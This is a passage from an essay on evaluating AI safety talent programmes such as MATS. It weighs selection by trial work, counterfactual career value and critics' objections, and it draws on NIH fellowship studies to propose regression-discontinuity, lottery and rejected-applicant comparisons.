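If applications predict poorly, a funder can let many people try some real work and then choose among them. Suppose a fellowship has 30 places, which cost $1,224,000 in total. It could choose the 30 fellows from their applications, or first put 300 applicants through a part-time project at $1,500 each (an assumed cost, within AI Safety Camp's range). The trial would add $450,000, or 37%, to the cost. If the 30 fellows would otherwise gain seven points each, choosing them by their work would have to raise the average gain to about 9.6 points to produce the same gain per dollar.

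An improvement of that size is plausible. In 2023, Kidd replied to critics on MATS's behalf that even two months could be too short to recognise a promising researcher, and that this was one reason for the four-month extension. The trial might also train some of the 270 people who did not go on, and show others cheaply that research did not suit them.

But a trial of real work identifies the people who are best at the work, who may not be the people who gain most from a place. Someone who produces an excellent paper in a part-time project, with little help, may have a high p₁ and a p₀ almost as high. A weaker candidate with no contacts in the field might gain more. Selectors could allow for this by asking applicants what they would do if rejected, as MATS asked its fellows in winter 2023–24, though applicants would soon learn which answer improved their chances.

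The case for an early search is strongest when the best people would otherwise choose other careers. Nanda expected to work in finance when he was at ESPR and for some time after. For a student like him, p₀ could be close to zero even though the student is likely to be outstanding at something. Most such people would never apply to an adult fellowship, so a fellowship that relies on applications cannot make up for their absence by selecting more carefully.

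AI companies now compete for these people too. 80,000 Hours points out that the companies can pay staff millions of dollars to speed up AI progress, while safety organisations have to rely more on good arguments. A 17-year-old with no salary to give up may listen more readily than a 25-year-old with a job offer. But a bad introduction could put the student off. 80,000 Hours thinks the most capable people may be the easiest to discourage, because they have high standards and good alternatives.

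The cost formula also leaves out the value of what people would otherwise have done. The world may lose little when a mathematician leaves a trading firm for AI safety, but it might lose a great deal if that mathematician would have developed vaccines. One reader of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* raised a similar concern about adults, saying that dozens of people with experience in public health and other good causes seemed to feel pressure to switch to AI. Another replied that two doctors with strong public-health backgrounds now did exceptional work on AI risk, and that many capable people stay away because they underrate themselves. Both can be right, and in either case a funder should subtract the value of the career a person gives up.

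### Funders and their critics

Bergal wants the field to do much more capacity-building, her term for work that increases the number and ability of people trying to prevent global catastrophes. She argues that someone who spends a little time persuading an equally talented friend to do direct work for life, instead of spending that time on direct work, nearly doubles their own lifetime contribution. The argument depends on how good the person's own work would have been and on how easily equally talented people change careers. She cites her team's surveys and interviews as evidence that people do change careers, but says she has no rigorous way to compare capacity-building with direct work.

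Even so, she believes that many people whom Apollo, Redwood, METR and Anthropic's safety teams are about to hire could start or help lead a capacity-building organisation, and would do more good there. In 2021 she thought her team's grants for such work were several times, perhaps ten times, as valuable as grants for technical research. She now thinks technical research offers much better opportunities than it did then.

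Shlegeris, whose organisation does the direct work, was more cautious when Bergal interviewed him. He described MATS and Redwood as two philosophies for getting more technical safety research done, and found it very unclear which was better. But he called MATS "at the very least competitive", and said its record had refuted the kind of rule of thumb by which people would have avoided working there early on. He did not know how many of the people Bergal had in mind could run such an organisation, but thought those who could should seriously consider it. His colleague Greenblatt agreed that the field does too little capacity-building, and would like practising researchers to do more of it themselves. Bergal collected these views to support her case, so they are not a fair sample of opinion. Redwood and MATS also overlap, since Kaufman spent his MATS fellowship at Redwood and then joined it.

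Critics worry that large programmes recruit more people than the field can use. Kidd replied for MATS in 2023 that alumni had already started three teams that were hiring, that more organisations and funders were likely to appear, and that people who went back to university or industry might return to the field with better skills. The first point matters most to funders because founders create jobs for other alumni. However, three teams could not employ everyone even then, and programmes have become much larger since.

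Critics also fear that newcomers will defer to famous mentors and stop questioning their assumptions. Kidd said that fellows spent far more time with one another than with their mentors, that each had to write a plan explaining which danger their project addressed and how it would help, and that several had changed mentors when their interests diverged. These are sensible precautions, but they do not show that fellows became more independent.

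A more serious worry is that safety programmes train people who go on to make AI more powerful. Kidd answered that the typical fellow was already a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and would probably have worked in AI anyway. This is a claim about p₀. If fellows would have learned the same skills elsewhere, MATS deserves less blame for those who join capabilities teams, but also less credit for training the rest.

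MATS also argued that one additional typical fellow working on safety was worth 5 to 10 typical capabilities researchers, because safety has more easy problems left and much capabilities work matters little. A staff member later put the ratio nearer 100. A funder does not need to accept either estimate, because MATS's career records show about eight alumni in safety jobs for each one in a capabilities job. At that ratio, the programme does net harm through this route only if one capabilities researcher does more harm than eight safety researchers do good.

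One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* objected that this way of counting includes people who may mostly speed up AI, because their safety research makes today's systems reliable enough to sell without solving the harder problem of controlling much more capable ones. Another argued that capacity-building led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and so has probably done more harm than good. Bergal replied that anyone who blames it for those companies must also credit it with the wider movement to prevent catastrophe, and that without the companies and the movement, the world would face the same risks with less preparation. She also expects new programmes to speed up AI much less than early ones may have done, because so much money now goes into AI regardless.

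Other objections concern time. A commenter who expected AI to outperform top human experts by 2028 guessed that half of the people starting in safety in the next year would never catch up with AI systems at research, and would already give less money to the earliest stages of recruitment. Bergal accepted that short timelines weaken the case for programmes aimed at high-school students, but she has often seen others, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved. Someone else added that this sometimes happens with high-school students too, but a few fast starters are not enough to justify a whole camp.

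Another reply to the 2028 argument was that people in AI safety do very little of their good through research. This sceptic held that most technical alignment work is useless, like most work in any field, and that people do more good by helping others understand the situation or by building tools for coordination. The first commenter answered that newcomers who cannot contribute to research will struggle to find mentors and collaborators. If the sceptic is right, funders should not aim to produce influential researchers, and a programme that produces good writers or negotiators may be worth more than either the camp or the fellowship.

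There is one argument for acting soon despite these doubts. A commenter expected donors who had made money from Anthropic to give much more to AI safety before long, which would make good people and projects scarcer than money. New programmes take time to set up and produce results, so a funder who waits for the money before starting them may have few people to spend it on.

### Studies that could settle it

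Economists have partly answered the same question about fellowships in medical research. Jacob and Lefgren (2007), in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, examined everyone who applied to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for a postdoctoral fellowship or a standard research grant between 1980 and 2000, including rejected applicants. Reviewers scored each application, and the NIH generally funded those with the best scores until the money ran out. Applicants just on either side of that cutoff should be nearly equal in ability, but only those on one side were likely to be funded, so a difference in their later work is good evidence that the funding had an effect. This method is called a *regression discontinuity* design.

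The cut-off did not fully determine who held a fellowship. Of the fellowship applicants who missed it, 7% got a fellowship anyway, while 26% of those who met it did not get one or turned it down. The chance of holding a fellowship therefore differed by 67 percentage points between the two groups, not 100. If the difference were also 67 points right at the cut-off, and people just inside it published 0.67 more papers than people just outside, the effect of holding a fellowship would be 0.67 ÷ 0.67, or one paper.

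Jacob and Lefgren estimated that a fellowship led to about one additional publication over five years, an increase of roughly 20%. It also raised the chance of publishing anything by 11%, and of publishing at least five papers by 23%. The final version of the study, *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (2011), reports the same one-paper gain. The research grants, which averaged $1.7 million, added a similar number of publications, but this was only a 7% increase because those applicants already published much more.

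The research grants may have had a small effect because applicants who missed one found money elsewhere. Papers by unsuccessful applicants were just as likely as those by successful ones to list at least one source of funding. A cut-off study of MATS would have the same problem, because a rejected applicant may join another fellowship a few months later. It would compare MATS with the next best option, so it would understate what fellowships do for the field as a whole. Its results would also apply only to borderline applicants, which is a drawback for judging past spending but useful to a funder deciding whether to pay for more places.

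Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*, dispute the method. They found that about one in eight NIH fellowship decisions did not follow the order of the scores, because staff also considered each institute's priorities. They instead matched fellows with similar applicants who had been turned down, and counted how many in each group later won a major independent grant, a reasonable medical counterpart to leading a research team. Before matching, 20.4% of fellows and 12.2% of the others had won one, a gap of 8.2 points. Matching reduced the estimated effect to between 2.6 and 4.6 points, so roughly half to two-thirds of the gap seems to come from selection.

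NIH fellowships give a real example of the cost formula. A fellowship cost about $49,000 in 2008, so each additional independent investigator cost between $1.1 million and $1.9 million, or more if the $49,000 covers only one year of a longer award. If MATS had an equally large effect on the chance of becoming influential, each additional influential researcher would cost between $0.9 million and $1.6 million. Its effect may be larger or smaller, but the NIH result is a reason not to credit MATS with all of the 10% of its alumni who founded start-ups.

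MATS has no single cut-off, since each group of mentors ranks its own applicants. The NIH did not have one either, so Jacob and Lefgren combined dozens of cut-offs from different institutes and years by measuring how far each application was from its own cut-off. MATS could similarly compare the last applicant each group accepted with the first it turned down. It could then check the method by comparing what the two sets of applicants had published before applying. A large difference would mean that the two sets were not really alike.

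A lottery would be more convincing. MATS could admit its clear favourites as usual, then draw lots for the remaining places among applicants whom mentors considered about equally good. If the true chances were 10% with a place and 3% without, the study would need about 190 people in each group for the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 30 winners and 30 losers per round, that would take seven rounds, or a little over two years now that MATS is moving to three rounds a year. Seeing what became of them would take several more years. For a camp that raised the chance from 1% to 3%, the study would need about 765 students in each group, which would take 25 years at 30 students a year. A lottery at a camp should therefore measure something more common, such as whether students later apply for an AI safety fellowship.

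The cheapest way to study a programme is to look up applicants it has already rejected. *Mentored training and its association with dissemination and implementation research output* compared 55 fellows in a US cancer-research programme with 47 unsuccessful applicants, using public records of publications and grants. The evaluators removed names from the abstracts before judging whether the work was relevant. AI safety programmes could do the same, since a judge who knows that someone attended MATS may rate their work more highly.

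Such a study also needs data on how productive people were before they applied. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* found that publications rose no more among Russian scientists who won a grant than among those who did not. Combining these results with studies from four other countries produced a small apparent benefit, but the author attributed it to winners who had already been publishing often and continued to develop. Looking up 500 rejected MATS finalists at 15 minutes each would take 125 hours. At an assumed $40 an hour, that would cost $5,000, about an eighth of the cost of one more fellow.
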